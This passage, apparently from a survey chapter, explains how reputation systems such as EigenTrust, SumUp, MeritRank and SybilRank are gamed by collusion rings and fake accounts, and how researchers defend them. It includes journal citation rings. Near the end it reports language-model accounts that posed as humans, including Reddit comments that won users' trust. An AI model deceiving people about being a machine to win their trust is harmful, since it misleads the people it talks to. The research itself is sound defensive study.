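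Like the boosters in a link farm, the fake accounts send the random walker back to their owner. With Traupman's damping factor of 0.85, these return visits can multiply a score by at most 3.6, but the owner needs some outside trust to multiply. Traupman's attackers gained because they already had positive scores. The type B collective uploaded only bad files, so it had almost no honest trust to multiply and did not gain.

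A dishonest pre-trusted member can do more harm. When such members created fake accounts and endorsed them, the fakes scored nine times higher on average than those created by other users, while the members' own scores fell by only about 5%. A dishonest pre-trusted member can therefore create reputable accounts and use them to cheat, with little damage to its main account's score. Traupman concluded that the power of pre-trusted members invites corruption.

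Traupman also found that EigenTrust scores grow roughly in line with the number of positive ratings. A user who trades a lot and cheats fairly often can therefore outscore an honest user who has traded less.

### When spies and uploaders divide the work

Donato, Paniccia and colleagues (2007), in *New Metrics for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, measured the percentages missing from the original tests of strategy D. In their simulation of 100 good peers and five pre-trusted ones, good peers uploaded a bad file 2% of the time. The table shows the share of downloads that were bad under EigenTrust.

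| Malicious share of network | A: acting alone | B: collective | C: part-time good behaviour | D: spies and partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 10% |
| 10% | 6% | 6% | 4% | 23% |
| 25% | 7% | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 10% | 22% | 56% |
| 70% | 14% | 15.5% | 25% | 60% |

When a quarter of the peers were malicious, the share of bad downloads was more than five times as high if they divided the work as it was if they all uploaded bad files.

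Suppose that honest peers give a fifth of their trust to the spies in a dishonest group, that the group gives no trust back, and that $\alpha$ is 0.15 with honest seeds. The group then holds 53% of the total score. The spies hold only 8%, and their partners hold the other 45%, although no honest peer trusts the partners directly.

This attack targets EigenTrust's central assumption that a peer that supplies good files will also rate others honestly. Spies supply good files, so checking those files will not expose them.

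Donato and colleagues' most successful repair scores peers by whom they endorse. A peer's "badness" depends on the negative ratings it receives, weighted by the raters' EigenTrust scores, and its "dishonesty" is the total badness of the peers it has endorsed. Spies have no badness, but their dishonesty is high because they endorse peers with many bad uploads. The repair reduced the share of bad downloads under strategy D to 2% or 3%, even when 70% of the network was malicious.

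The repair helped much less when malicious peers uploaded bad files but rated others truthfully, because there were no lies to detect. At the 70% level, it reduced bad downloads only from 13% to 11%. It also penalised some good peers, though careful tuning kept that share below 3%. Because the repair counts negative ratings again, it could make slander worthwhile. Donato and colleagues left to future work the problem of groups that discredit honest peers.

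Researchers are still exploring ways to hold peers accountable for their endorsements. In 2026, *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* raised the same objection to existing systems, that peers who give misleading endorsements may face no serious consequences.

### Collusion in the Maze network

Evidence from real users comes from Maze, a file-sharing network that researchers at Peking University built and ran. *An Empirical Study of Collusion Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2007) examined the network's complete logs from 19 February to 24 March 2005, when more than 161,000 users made over 32 million transfers totalling more than 437 terabytes.

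Maze used a points system instead of EigenTrust. Users gained 1.5 points for each megabyte they uploaded and lost at most one point for each megabyte they downloaded. Those with more points got faster downloads. Maze's users had voted for the higher rate for uploads to encourage sharing, but it let two users both gain points by sending each other files. If each sent the other 10 gigabytes, each would gain at least 5,000 points.

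The researchers built four detectors to find users who exploited the system:

- The repetition detector looked for users who sent the same content to the same person again and again. Of about 4.5 million uploader–downloader links, 890 carried more than five times as much traffic as unique data. One user had uploaded a 3-gigabyte DVD image 29 times.
- The pair detector compared the traffic between two users with everything the two uploaded. Among 28,000 pairs who had exchanged files, 73 had sent more to each other than to everyone else.
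- The spam-account detector counted how many accounts a user's customers had per physical machine. Most users had a ratio between one and two, but a few had ratios as high as seven.
- The traffic-concentration detector measured the share of a user's uploads that went to a single machine. This was typically about 10% for users who uploaded 10 gigabytes and about 1% for those who uploaded a terabyte. Seven users had uploaded more than 50 gigabytes and sent over 60% of it to one machine.

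Most colluding groups were pairs, and groups of three or more who swapped files with one another were rare. The partners usually had similar internet addresses, which suggests that they were close together and had fast connections.

The other common shape was a star, which resembles a link farm. A user at the centre uploaded files to several accounts that uploaded nothing back and appeared to belong to the same user. Each new account came with 4,096 points, which it passed to the main account by "buying" files from it. Most of these accounts were active for only a day or two.

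The detectors could only show suspicious patterns, since the logs didn't record anyone's intentions. For example, the repetition detector flagged a star around a user the researchers call Ted. But the researchers judged that Ted was probably innocent, because Ted had uploaded 3.8 terabytes, more than anyone else that month, and the accounts around Ted had unrelated addresses.

The colluders had also not tried to hide, because Maze had no defence against them. They could have defeated the repetition detector by changing a single bit in a file before sending it again.

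### EigenTrust on the Maze logs

Lian and colleagues then calculated the scores EigenTrust would have given these users. They made each user's trust in another proportional to the amount of data the first had downloaded from the second. They chose ten well-known users they had dealt with on the Maze forum as seeds, and set $\alpha$ to 0.1.

Among the 9,568 users who had uploaded more than 10 gigabytes, the scores fell into two bands. For similar amounts of uploading, users in the high band scored about 1,000 times higher than the 551 users in the low band. Many of the 14 colluders the researchers had identified were in the high band, although the researchers had expected to find them in the low band. Some were in the low band, and one scored zero.

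One of these, a user called Larry, had uploaded 29.7 gigabytes, 29 of them to colluding partners. But Ted, one of the ten seeds, had downloaded 734 kilobytes from Larry. That transfer raised Larry's score about eightfold. Without it, Larry would have ranked 1,905th instead of 334th.

The restart equation accounts for nearly all of this increase. Restarts alone gave each seed at least 1% of the total score. Ted uploaded a great deal but downloaded only 124 megabytes all month, so Larry's 734 kilobytes earned him 0.59% of Ted's trust. Larry therefore gained at least 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.0059, or 0.000053, and the measured gain was 0.000058.

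This happens because every rater has the same total trust to give, so each download by someone who rarely downloads gives the uploader a large share of that person's trust. Larry had uploaded another 200 megabytes to other highly rated users. Without those uploads as well, Larry's score would have been almost 900 times lower.

On the web, a link from a highly respected site is hard to get. On Maze, people chose sources mainly by who had the file, so a colluder could get a seed's endorsement by having something the seed wanted. Raising $\alpha$ protects a ranking when colluders are far from the seeds, but it helps a colluder whom a seed has endorsed, so relying less on the seeds would have lowered Larry's score.

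EigenTrust also gave low scores to generous users. One example is Wayne, a student or employee at a university, who uploaded files to 722 accounts on 614 machines, mostly within the same university. The university's users exchanged 15 terabytes among themselves and downloaded 5.6 terabytes from outside, but uploaded only 172 gigabytes to outsiders. *Robust Incentives via Multi-level Tit-for-tat* (Lian, Peng and colleagues, 2006), an earlier paper from the Maze team, reports that the university had 4,224 users and estimates that about 5% of Maze's users belonged to similar clusters.

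If we take those traffic totals as a rough guide to trust, outsiders gave the university about 0.04% of their trust, and the university gave outsiders 27% of its own. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and all the seeds are outside the university, the university would get about 0.1% of the total score despite having 2.6% of the users. Wayne's contribution made little difference because it went to people whose own votes had almost no weight.

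The formula does not distinguish a ring of colluding users from a community that mostly serves itself. It may be reasonable for outsiders to give the university a low score, but Wayne's colleagues had good reason to trust Wayne.

Traffic concentration separated these users better than EigenTrust did. All 14 colluders had high concentration, while Wayne and another local distributor had low concentration. But the researchers had also used this measure to help identify the colluders, so the comparison favours traffic concentration.

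The Maze results are only a partial test of EigenTrust, because the researchers measured trust by volume and had no ratings of whether files were good. The colluders were trying to earn points, and Larry's file for Ted may have been genuine. Maze wasn't using EigenTrust, so nobody had a reason to attack it. This makes Larry's high rank more worrying, because he got it without trying, and somebody who understood the formula could have sought out the seeds deliberately.

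### Later repairs

Researchers have tested most repairs only in simulation. The Maze team's multi-level tit-for-tat came closest to a field test. Under this scheme, each user first ranks people who request files by personal experience of downloading from them. If the user has never downloaded from a requester, the scheme uses the experience of people the user has downloaded from. It uses EigenTrust scores only when neither source helps.

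Lian and colleagues simulated this scheme on the recorded Maze traffic. Personal experience covered only about 3% of uploads, but adding the second level raised coverage to about 60%. Larry later downloaded from 73 users, 16 of whom still gave Larry priority. At the rest, Larry's place in the queue fell by more than a factor of ten. Wayne downloaded from three users at Wayne's university, and two of them moved Wayne up the queue. The paper describes the scheme as ready to deploy in Maze, but its detailed results cover only four users and include none from live use.

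Traupman also proposed personal rankings, partly to remove the danger of corrupt seeds. Each user would choose seeds from a large list, so an attacker would have no fixed group to infiltrate. The random walker also could not visit anyone twice between restarts, so fake accounts could no longer send it back to their owner. An attacker could still send the walker to dead-end accounts to keep it away from competitors, but Traupman proved that this raises a score by a factor of at most $1/(1-c^3)$, or 2.6 at the usual value of $c$.

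Other repairs keep one ranking for everyone but try to identify dishonest raters. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *EigenTrust++*, first tested what happens when peers with good files sometimes rate others dishonestly. When 40% of good peers' ratings were dishonest and 10% to 30% of the network was malicious, EigenTrust led to more bad downloads than choosing sources at random, even under the simple strategies A and B, which it had handled well when good peers rated honestly.

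They also found that under strategy C the share of bad downloads rose as the iteration continued. With each round, peers who had earned trust passed more of it to their dishonest partners.

EigenTrust++ therefore gives more weight to raters who agree with one another. If $r_{uw}$ is peer $u$'s average rating of peer $w$, and $u$ and $v$ have both rated $m$ peers, their similarity is

$$\text{sim}(u,v) = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_w (r_{uw}-r_{vw})^2}.$$

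Trust spreads only where the weighted sum of similarity and direct trust passes a threshold, and similarity makes up 85% of the weight. In simulations, EigenTrust++ matched EigenTrust under strategies A and B and clearly reduced bad downloads under C and D. A careful group of colluders could still try to look similar to honest raters by rating most outsiders fairly and lying only about its own members.

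EigenTrust++ also rates a peer by the proportion of its uploads that were good, instead of the number of good uploads minus the number of bad ones. Under the old rule, a peer with 10,000 good uploads and 9,980 bad ones got the same rating as one with 20 good uploads and no bad ones. The new rule fixes that, but it gives a perfect rating to a peer whose only upload was good, which could make initial trust easier to earn.

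In *Using Trust and Reputation for Detecting Groups of Colluded Agents*, Cotronei, Giuffrè and colleagues (2024) look for whole groups of colluding users. They sort users into clusters whose members give each other high and roughly equal trust, compute EigenTrust scores, remove every cluster whose average score falls below a threshold, and repeat until no such cluster remains.

In a simulation with 10,000 users, a quarter of them malicious, 97% of the users that this method flagged were colluders, compared with 77% for the researchers' previous method. The new method took about 1,700 seconds to run, while the previous one took just over 100. The administrator has to choose the threshold, and the researchers say they still need to test the method on real data.

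The Maze example suggests that such a test should check whether the method removes groups like Wayne's university. The method treats a group as colluding if its members trust each other highly and outsiders don't trust them. The university fits that description, so the method might well remove it.

Researchers have proposed repairs in the nineteen years since the Maze study, but *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) still lists Sybil attacks, collusion and fake reviews as weaknesses of reputation models such as EigenTrust. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, argues that a system should score each participant by the weakest of several signals, so that inflating one of them gains nothing. In simulations on synthetic data, fake identities and collusion rings lost rank under this rule once they cheated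 more than a little, but honest participants' ranks also matched the quality of their work less closely.

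## Fake identities and defences that count trust links

Some users on Maze opened extra accounts to feed points to their main one, and Maze did nothing to stop them from opening more. Douceur (2002) showed in *The Sybil Attack* that without a central authority to certify identities, one party can pose as many, except under conditions that Douceur calls extreme and unrealistic.

A computer on an open network receives only messages, so it cannot directly observe whether two identities belong to two people. It can set each identity a task that uses up a resource, such as a puzzle that takes computing power to solve. But the weakest honest participant has to be able to complete the task, so someone with 50 times that participant's computing power can pose as 50 people. All identities also have to be tested at the same time, or one machine can do the tasks in turn. Letting accepted identities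 vouch for new ones doesn't help much, because an attacker with enough accepted identities can vouch for any number of new ones.

Designers still use such tests, but according to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, the tests are meant to discourage attacks rather than prevent them. That is sometimes not enough. For example, an attacker needs only two identities to attack anonymity on Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. *A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2025) still attributes the weakness of peer-to-peer networks to the lack of admission control and of any trusted authority.

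If a network can't keep fake identities out, its ranking has to work with them inside.

### Copying the whole network

In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no symmetric scoring rule is sybilproof, except trivial ones such as giving everyone the same score. In their proof, the attacker copies the entire network.

In the earlier example with three raters, a uniform restart at $\alpha$ = 0.15 gives A a score of 0.402, B 0.306 and C 0.292. Suppose C then registers three fake identities, A′, B′ and C′, which rate one another exactly as A, B and C do. The network now has two identical halves with no links between them. Swapping the halves leaves the network unchanged, so a symmetric rule must give A′ the same score as A.

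So C, who was last, now owns an account tied for first place. C's four accounts together hold 65% of the total score. With nine copies of the network instead of one, C would hold 93%. If C adds one more fake that rates only A′, then A′ moves ahead of A. This works even if no honest rater trusts any of the fakes.

Loiseau's lecture slides *Network Economics* (2016) also state a stronger version of the theorem, in which symmetric rules fail even if the attacker may add only one extra account.

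The proof depends on three assumptions, and a designer can try to break any of them. First, identities must be free, since copying a network of a million accounts would otherwise be expensive. An operator who picks the participants, as the operators of most language-model rankings do, has some control over how many identities an attacker gets. Second, the attacker must be able to write any ratings between its own accounts. Third, the rule must have no privileged starting point. If restarts go only to A, then A and A′ are no longer interchangeable, and the copies score zero because no chain of trust leads from A to them.

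Most defences break the last assumption, so that the attacker needs at least one attack edge, a link of trust from an honest participant.

### Fakes that spend their own scores

A starting point doesn't prevent every kind of manipulation. On the web, a spammer usually wants one page to rank highly and doesn't care how the pages boosting it rank. In a network whose members do work for one another, such as uploading files, each fake with a decent score can also request work. *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms* (Seuken and Parkes, 2011) proves an impossibility result for this setting, even though each member ranks the others from its own point of view.

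They consider rules with four properties:

- Members who have had no dealings with anyone don't affect the other scores.
- From a given member's viewpoint, scores don't depend on the others' names.
- In at least some situations, a single good report from a contact raises a stranger above the default score.
- Nobody gains by lying about work given or received.

Seuken and Parkes argue that together these let an attacker get work for nothing, though they all sound desirable. Suppose that member $j$ has done some work for member $i$, so $i$ takes $j$'s reports into account. If $j$ reported that a stranger $k$ had done 10 units of work for $j$, $i$ would be willing to work for $k$. Instead, $j$ registers a fake, $s$, and makes the same report about $s$. Since $i$ can't tell $s$ from $k$, it works for $s$. Once $s$ has used up its score, $j$ does the same with another fake.

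Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, found a gap in this argument. Seuken and Parkes had counted only new work, and $j$ does none during the attack. But $j$ had to work for $i$ beforehand, or $i$ would have ignored the report. This earlier work is the attack edge, and once it is counted, a fake that obtains a limited amount of work no longer gives the attacker an unlimited return. Stannat and colleagues say that Seuken and Parkes accepted the correction.

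They then repaired the theorem by adding the condition that the first fake's score must not fall when $j$ vouches for a second fake. Under this condition, $m$ fakes can obtain about $m$ times as much work from the same attack edge, so the return grows without limit as $m$ increases.

The repaired theorem shows that a designer should make the fakes behind an attack edge share a fixed amount of trust. If each fake gets the full amount, the attacker can gain more trust just by registering more fakes.

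Stannat and colleagues give a set of conditions that limit the total score fakes can gain. For example, any number of fakes side by side must not score more in total than one fake alone, and the total score of a chain of fakes must stay finite however long the chain gets. Many random-walk rules meet these two conditions, since a walker at $j$ can move to only one of $j$'s contacts at a time. These rules also lower the scores of honest people. If $j$ is honest and vouches for twenty good colleagues, each gets a twentieth of what a single colleague would have got.

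Limiting an attacker's score also may not limit what the attacker gains from it. In personalised PageRank, where every restart returns to the member doing the ranking, the scores sum to 1 whatever the attacker does. But if members work only for whoever ranks highest, a small increase in score can bring in a great deal of work. Stannat and colleagues mention an attack of this kind that needs just one fake identity, joined to its owner by heavily weighted links in both directions.

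Seuken and Parkes suggested another repair, which is to remove every possible set of up to $K$ members in turn, recalculate the scores each time, and give each member the lowest score it gets. An attacker with at most $K$ fakes then gains nothing from their praise, because one of the calculations leaves all of them out. The attacker could still use fakes to lower a competitor's score, but the fakes would have to do real work first. They suggest that $K$ = 2 might be useful where people can easily get two internet addresses, one at home and one at work, but would have to pay for a third.

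The rule takes a lot of computation, though, because with 1,000 members and $K$ = 2, there are about half a million sets to remove. It also ignores any praise that comes from only one or two members. If members meet at random, the chance that a newcomer has $K$ reports falls exponentially as $K$ grows.

### Limiting trust by the links that carry it

A more direct way to make fakes share trust is to give each link a capacity. Suppose a trusted seed, S, wants to count votes. S trusts A, B and C, and each of them trusts three friends, which makes 12 honest voters. One of C's friends, Fay, trusts an attacker, X, who controls 100 fakes.

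All the fake votes have to cross the link between Fay and X, so if each link can carry one vote, only one fake vote can reach S. The limit stays at one even if X registers a million fakes and links them in any pattern. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the most that can flow between two parts of a network equals the smallest total capacity of any set of links that separates them. The attack edges separate the honest accounts from the fakes, so the fakes can't get more votes through than those edges can carry.

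That limit holds only if S counts all the votes in a single calculation. If S calculates a separate maximum flow to each account, every calculation can reuse the link from Fay to X, so X and its 100 fakes each score 1. Such a rule is sybilproof in the narrow sense that no fake scores higher than X could alone, but it leaves X with 101 accounts in good standing. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) makes this objection to using an earlier sybilproof reputation system for voting.

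Maximum flow protects an account's score better than it protects its rank. Loiseau says that an attacker can still improve its rank, whereas Stannat and colleagues say that it cannot. An example supports Loiseau. Suppose S gives V a link of capacity 3 and R a link of capacity 1, and V gives R a link of capacity 3. R scores 4 and V scores 3. If V removes its link to R, R falls to 1 and V moves ahead with its own score still at 3.

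It also matters who can declare a link. BarterCast, a flow-based system built into the file-sharing program Tribler, accepted the larger figure when two members' reports about their dealings differed. Seuken, Tang and Parkes (2010), in *Accounting Mechanisms for Distributed Work Systems*, showed that a member who had done no work could exploit this rule to raise its score from 0 to 30, by claiming to have worked for three others who were in credit with the member checking the score. Those three had never dealt with the liar, so they had filed no reports to contradict the claim, and the liar had in effect created its own attack edges.

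Seuken and colleagues proposed ignoring reports from anyone currently competing for the work. They thought lying was a more urgent problem than fake identities (Sybil attacks), because BarterCast's developers had not yet seen such attacks in practice, while users had long run modified programs that misreported their uploads.

### Advogato and SumUp

With one vote per link, S can collect only three votes because it has only three links, so nine of the 12 honest votes never reach it. If every link could carry four votes, S could collect all 12, but X could replace up to four of them with fake ones. A flow-based defence has to carry many honest votes near the seed without giving the same capacity to the attack edges.

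Advogato, a community site for free-software developers that Raph Levien launched in 1999, limited how many fake accounts it would accept. Members certified one another as apprentices, journeyers or masters, and the site sent a flow of trust through these certifications from a few seed members. Accounts closer to the seeds had more capacity to carry this flow, and each accepted account used up one unit. The number of bad accounts the site could accept therefore depended on the capacity of the honest members who had certified them, and creating more fakes did not raise that limit.

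This worked for deciding whom to admit to a community of developers, but it suits mass voting less well. Tran and colleagues point out that Advogato gives a positive reputation to only a small set of accounts, so most users could not vote.

Their own system, SumUp, adjusts capacity to the number of people voting. The vote collector hands out $C_{max}$ tickets, roughly one for each vote it expects. Each account keeps one ticket and divides the rest among the accounts it trusts that are one step further from the collector. A link's capacity is one more than the number of tickets that pass along it, except that the collector's own links get no extra unit. Where the tickets have run out, every link can carry one vote.

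In the example, S hands out 12 tickets, four each to A, B and C. Each keeps one and gives one to each friend. The links from S can carry four votes, the links to the friends can carry two, and links further away can carry one. All 12 honest votes can now get through, and the damage X can do depends on who trusts it.

| Attacker's position | Most fake votes that can reach S |
|---|---|
| Trusted by a friend of A, B or C | 1 |
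| In place of one of C's friends | 2 |
| In place of C, trusted directly by S | 4 |

SumUp relies on two observations. The first is that few users vote on any one item, so the tickets usually run out close to the collector. On the news site Digg, for example, 99% of popular articles had fewer than 4,000 votes, about 1% of active users. The second is that attack edges probably lie further out if they are rare and fall at random.

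Tran and colleagues tested SumUp on friendship data from YouTube and Flickr and on an artificial network of 3 million users. They added ten attackers, each with links from ten honest users, creating 100 attack edges. When at most a tenth of the honest users voted, SumUp let through about one fake vote per attack edge. SybilLimit, an earlier defence that decides once and for all which accounts to accept, let through about 30 per attack edge. SumUp also collected over 90% of the honest votes when fewer than 1% of honest users voted.

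An attack edge next to the collector does far more damage. In one test, the collector had four links, one of which led to the attacker. SumUp sets $C_{max}$ by starting small and doubling it while enough votes keep arriving, so the attacker's own votes raised it. With 400 honest voters, $C_{max}$ reached 3,200, and the attacker cast a quarter of that, or 800 votes, twice as many as the honest users.

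If the collector notices the bad votes, SumUp can recover by penalising every link on the path to the bad voter. Punishing only the fake account would be useless because the attacker can register another. After one round of feedback, the attacker's votes fell from 800 to 97. Twelve rounds removed 90% of the attack edges, and about ten more removed the rest, while SumUp continued to collect over 80% of the honest votes. But SumUp slowly restores removed links so that honest users don't lose their votes permanently, and this gives the attacker another chance.

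### What SumUp found on Digg

Tran and colleagues also ran SumUp on almost four years of real votes from Digg, where users voted articles onto the front page. They used the account of Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, as the collector and the site's "follow" links as the trust network. SumUp collected nearly all the votes for most of the popular articles. It collected less than half for about 0.5% of them, which the researchers treated as suspicious.

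The researchers inspected 30 of these suspicious articles by hand. One was an advertisement, four had few votes in total, and for ten, more than 30% of the voters had registered on the day the article was submitted. The other 15 showed no obvious sign of an attack. The researchers suggest this may be because vote sellers on Digg often promoted ordinary or even good articles for their clients.

The researchers had no record of which users were cheating, but they found that articles with a low share of collected votes later received more "buries", Digg's negative votes. This fits their interpretation, though honest users might also bury an article that a crowd of genuine newcomers had pushed onto the front page.

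In most of the suspicious cases, an unusually large share of votes came from outside the main connected part of the follow network, mostly from accounts that nobody followed. SumUp discards such votes whether they come from fakes or from real people who have just joined. As far as anyone knew, Digg's ranking didn't use the follow network in this way, so the attackers had no reason to seek followers. The Digg data therefore show that SumUp can catch attackers who ignore trust links, but not how hard it would be for attackers to get those links if they needed them.

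Five of the articles had a more elaborate pattern, in which about 30 accounts that had voted for the article were linked to a single voter. These accounts had all joined on the day the article was submitted and had similar usernames. SumUp handles this pattern well because all their votes have to pass through one account.

### MeritRank and repeated attacks

Online organisations that pay members according to reputation have a similar problem, since every fake with a positive score can collect a payment. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) conjecture in *MeritRank* that no reputation system can resist fakes completely, work for every kind of contribution and do without a trusted party all at once. MeritRank is designed to limit what fakes can earn rather than to resist them completely.

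They begin with three personalised rules that researchers had described as tolerant of fake accounts, and show a weak point in each.

| Rule | Attack that works |
|---|---|
| Personalised PageRank | The attacker and a fake endorse each other, so the random walker keeps coming back |
| Personalised hitting time (the chance that a walk from the seed reaches an account before it ends) | The fakes form a long chain, and every account on it gets some score |
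| Maximum flow | The fakes sit side by side, and each gets as much as one would alone |

MeritRank combines several limits on what an attacker can gain from fakes. It converts each member's ratings into shares that sum to 1, as the trust matrix does, so fakes that the attacker endorses directly must split that endorsement. It also ends the random walk with probability $\alpha$ at each step, which limits the gain from a chain of fakes. Under the hitting-time rule, if each fake passes the walker only to the next, the fakes' total score is at most $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ times the attacker's own. This limit is 5.7 times the attacker's score at $\alpha$ = 0.15 and 1.5 times at $\alpha$ = 0.4, the value used in most of the experiments.

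MeritRank's most distinctive feature is a penalty for accounts that depend on one intermediary. It multiplies an account's score by $1-\beta$ if nearly all the walks that reach the account pass through one other account. Fakes usually depend on their owner like this, so at $\beta$ = 0.5 they lose half their score, but an honest newcomer endorsed by only one member does too. An attacker can avoid the penalty by getting attack edges from different parts of the network and spreading them among its fakes.

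Nasrulin and colleagues simulated attacks on about three years of forum activity from MakerDAO, an organisation that manages a cryptocurrency. The data covered 2,057 members and 35,853 links, with likes, replies and votes serving as endorsements. Each week, the ten members with the highest reputation became the seeds. The simulated attacker was also one of the ten most reputable members, so it started close to the source of trust, and it could add fake identities every week.

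Raising $\alpha$ reduced the attacker's gain, and the penalty reduced it further. The random-walk rules resisted the attack better than maximum flow did. Relative to the protection it gave, the penalty distorted members' scores less than raising $\alpha$ did. However, the researchers measured distortion only as the difference from the unadjusted scores, and had no independent measure of who deserved a high score.

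Nasrulin and colleagues found that letting old ratings fade helped the attacker, who gained more the faster the ratings faded. The fading was meant to stop an attacker from relying on endorsements it had earned long ago. But the attacker could create new fake identities with fresh ratings every week, while honest members' older endorsements lost their value.

### Friendships as trust links

Social networks seem well suited to these defences because they have millions of links that both sides have agreed to. If people accept only friends they know, an attacker can create any number of accounts but will struggle to connect them to real users. The network should then have a large region of real users and a region of fake accounts, with few links between them.

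SybilRank, which Qiang Cao and colleagues published in 2012, uses short random walks to look for this gap. It starts with all the trust on seed accounts that staff have checked. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends, and the process stops after a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the network's size. SybilRank then ranks the accounts by their trust divided by their number of friends.

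The early stop is essential because fakes could otherwise catch up by befriending one another. Where all links are mutual, a long enough walk visits each account in proportion to its number of friends, wherever it started. In a short walk, little trust crosses the attack edges. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the honest region's trust leaks out in each round, the fakes hold at most a share $w\varepsilon$ of the trust after $w$ rounds. Suppose a network has 11 million accounts, a tenth of them fake, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. After 23 rounds, the fakes hold at most 2.3% of the trust, and the average fake has at most about a fifth as much as the average real account.

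Tuenti, a Spanish social network with about 11 million users, tried SybilRank on its own accounts. About 90% of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts deserved suspension. When staff inspected accounts that other users had reported, only about 5% were fake. SybilRank therefore saved staff from inspecting many real accounts. But the 90% figure applies only to the bottom of the list, and fakes with many real friends would have ranked higher, where nobody was checking.

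Honest users can also end up at the bottom of the ranking. Real social networks consist of close-knit communities with relatively few links between them, much like Wayne's university on Maze. A community without a seed can look like a region of fakes when trust spreads for only a few rounds. SybilRank tries to avoid this by placing seeds in many communities, so somebody has to find those communities and check accounts in each.

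### When attack edges are cheap

Fake accounts on Renren, then one of China's largest social networks, did not form a region of their own. In 2011, Zhi Yang and colleagues reported on more than 100,000 fakes that they had detected and another 560,000 that Renren had caught. Most had befriended real users and had no links to other fakes. When two fakes were friends, it was usually by accident.

This defeats the defence even though the theorems still hold. SumUp still lets through about one fake vote per attack edge, so if every fake has a real friend, every fake can vote. In the example with S, X's 100 fakes could cast only one vote because they all depended on Fay. If five of them each persuade a different friend of A, B or C to accept them, five can vote.

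The fakes on Renren got these links by asking for them. Yazan Boshmaf and colleagues measured how easy this is by running 102 automated accounts, or socialbots, on Facebook for eight weeks in 2011. The socialbots first sent requests to about 5,000 people chosen at random, and 19% accepted. They then sent requests to friends of the people who had accepted, and 59% accepted. Sharing a friend made a stranger look more trustworthy, and the acceptance rate reached about 80% among people who had many friends in common with a socialbot.

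So attack edges can become easier to create as an attack goes on. SumUp's proofs assume that attack edges are placed at random, but a socialbot with one friend in a community can go on to befriend the other members. It can also befriend users closer to the seeds if its operator knows or can guess which accounts are seeds.

Language models could make it even easier for fake accounts to gain trust links from real users, because they can hold a separate conversation with each target. The early evidence is mixed. In 2023, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer described 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write their posts. The accounts formed a dense cluster, a pattern that trust-link defences can detect, but the researchers found them because some had posted the model's refusal messages by mistake.

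In a more worrying case, which came to light in 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to post more than 1,700 comments over several months in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Users didn't know they were talking to machines, and they gave the accounts more than 100 "deltas", the forum's award for a comment that changes someone's view. If the forum had used deltas as trust links, each delta would have been an attack edge.

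Neither case measures how hard it would be for a language model to win a link that people give sparingly, such as a professional certification on Advogato. That difficulty matters more than the number of fakes. A defence that counts trust links can guarantee that an attacker's influence grows only with its attack edges, so it works only where honest people rarely vouch for strangers, even out of politeness. Boshmaf's 102 socialbots collected 3,055 friendships, about 30 each. SumUp can reduce the damage from well-connected attackers by ignoring all but three of each account's incoming links, but each socialbot would have needed only one link to vote.

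## Collusion rings in peer review and journal citation

Collusion rings form among journals and conference referees, even though neither can be created as easily as a website account. A journal takes years to establish, and a referee usually needs a record of published research. Editors trade citations to raise their journals' rankings, and referees who are also authors trade favourable reviews. Conference organisers have the advantage of choosing who reviews each paper, whereas nobody can choose which papers a journal's authors cite.

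### How journal rankings weight citations

The impact factor, the best-known journal ranking, is the average number of citations that a journal's articles from the previous two years receive in a given year. A citation from an obscure journal counts as much as one from a famous journal.

Eigenfactor is an eigenvector ranking, so a citation counts for more when it comes from a high-scoring journal. *The Eigenfactor Metrics* (West, Bergstrom and Bergstrom, 2010) describes the ranking as a random walk in which a researcher follows citations from journal to journal forever. In 2006, *Nature* scored 1.99, which means the researcher would spend about 2% of the time on *Nature*, one of roughly 7,600 journals. Listing more references doesn't give a journal more influence, because the references split its vote. In a field where papers typically cite 80 articles, each citation carries 1/80 of a vote.

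Eigenfactor ignores citations from a journal to itself. If it counted them, the random researcher would stay twice as long on each visit to a journal that sent half its references to itself. West and colleagues excluded self-citations to give editors less opportunity and less reason to game the score.

The SCImago Journal Rank (SJR) uses Scopus, a larger database, and limits self-citations instead of removing them. *The SJR indicator* (González-Pereira, Guerrero-Bote and Moya-Anegón, 2009) introduced the original version, in which a journal could direct at most 33% of its references to itself. Citations distribute 90% of the total score. Almost all of the rest goes to journals in proportion to the number of papers they publish, and only 0.01% is split equally. A ring therefore gains almost nothing by founding an empty journal, but a journal that publishes many papers could still work like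 a booster page in a link farm.

Guerrero-Bote and Moya-Anegón (2012), in *A further step forward in measuring journals' scientific prestige*, revised the formula to avoid "problems similar to link farms". A journal can now pass at most 50% of its score to any one journal, including itself, and at most 10% through a single citation. The 10% limit addresses a more extreme form of what happened on Maze, where one small download by Ted greatly raised Larry's rank. It would not have affected that download, which carried only 0.59% of Ted's trust. The 50% limit doesn't stop two journals from keeping all their score between them, because each can give half to itself and half to the other.

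The revised SJR also gives more weight to citations between journals on similar topics. Two journals count as similar if papers cite them alongside the same other journals. The weighting makes citations from an unrelated field less useful to a ring, but helps a ring whose members all work in the same field.

### A journal that topped its field

In 2008, the *International Journal of Nonlinear Sciences and Numerical Simulation* (IJNSNS) had an impact factor of 8.91, the highest of 175 journals in applied mathematics. The next two journals, both highly respected, had impact factors of 3.69 and 2.80. In *Nefarious Numbers*, Arnold and Fowler (2010) investigated where IJNSNS's citations came from.

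Only 7% of the citations that counted towards the impact factor came from IJNSNS itself. More than 20% came from a single issue of another journal, which contained the proceedings of a conference that IJNSNS's editor-in-chief had organised. The editor had also been responsible for that issue's peer review. Another 14% came from a special issue of a third journal that the same person guest-edited. In total, over 70% had some connection to IJNSNS's editors.

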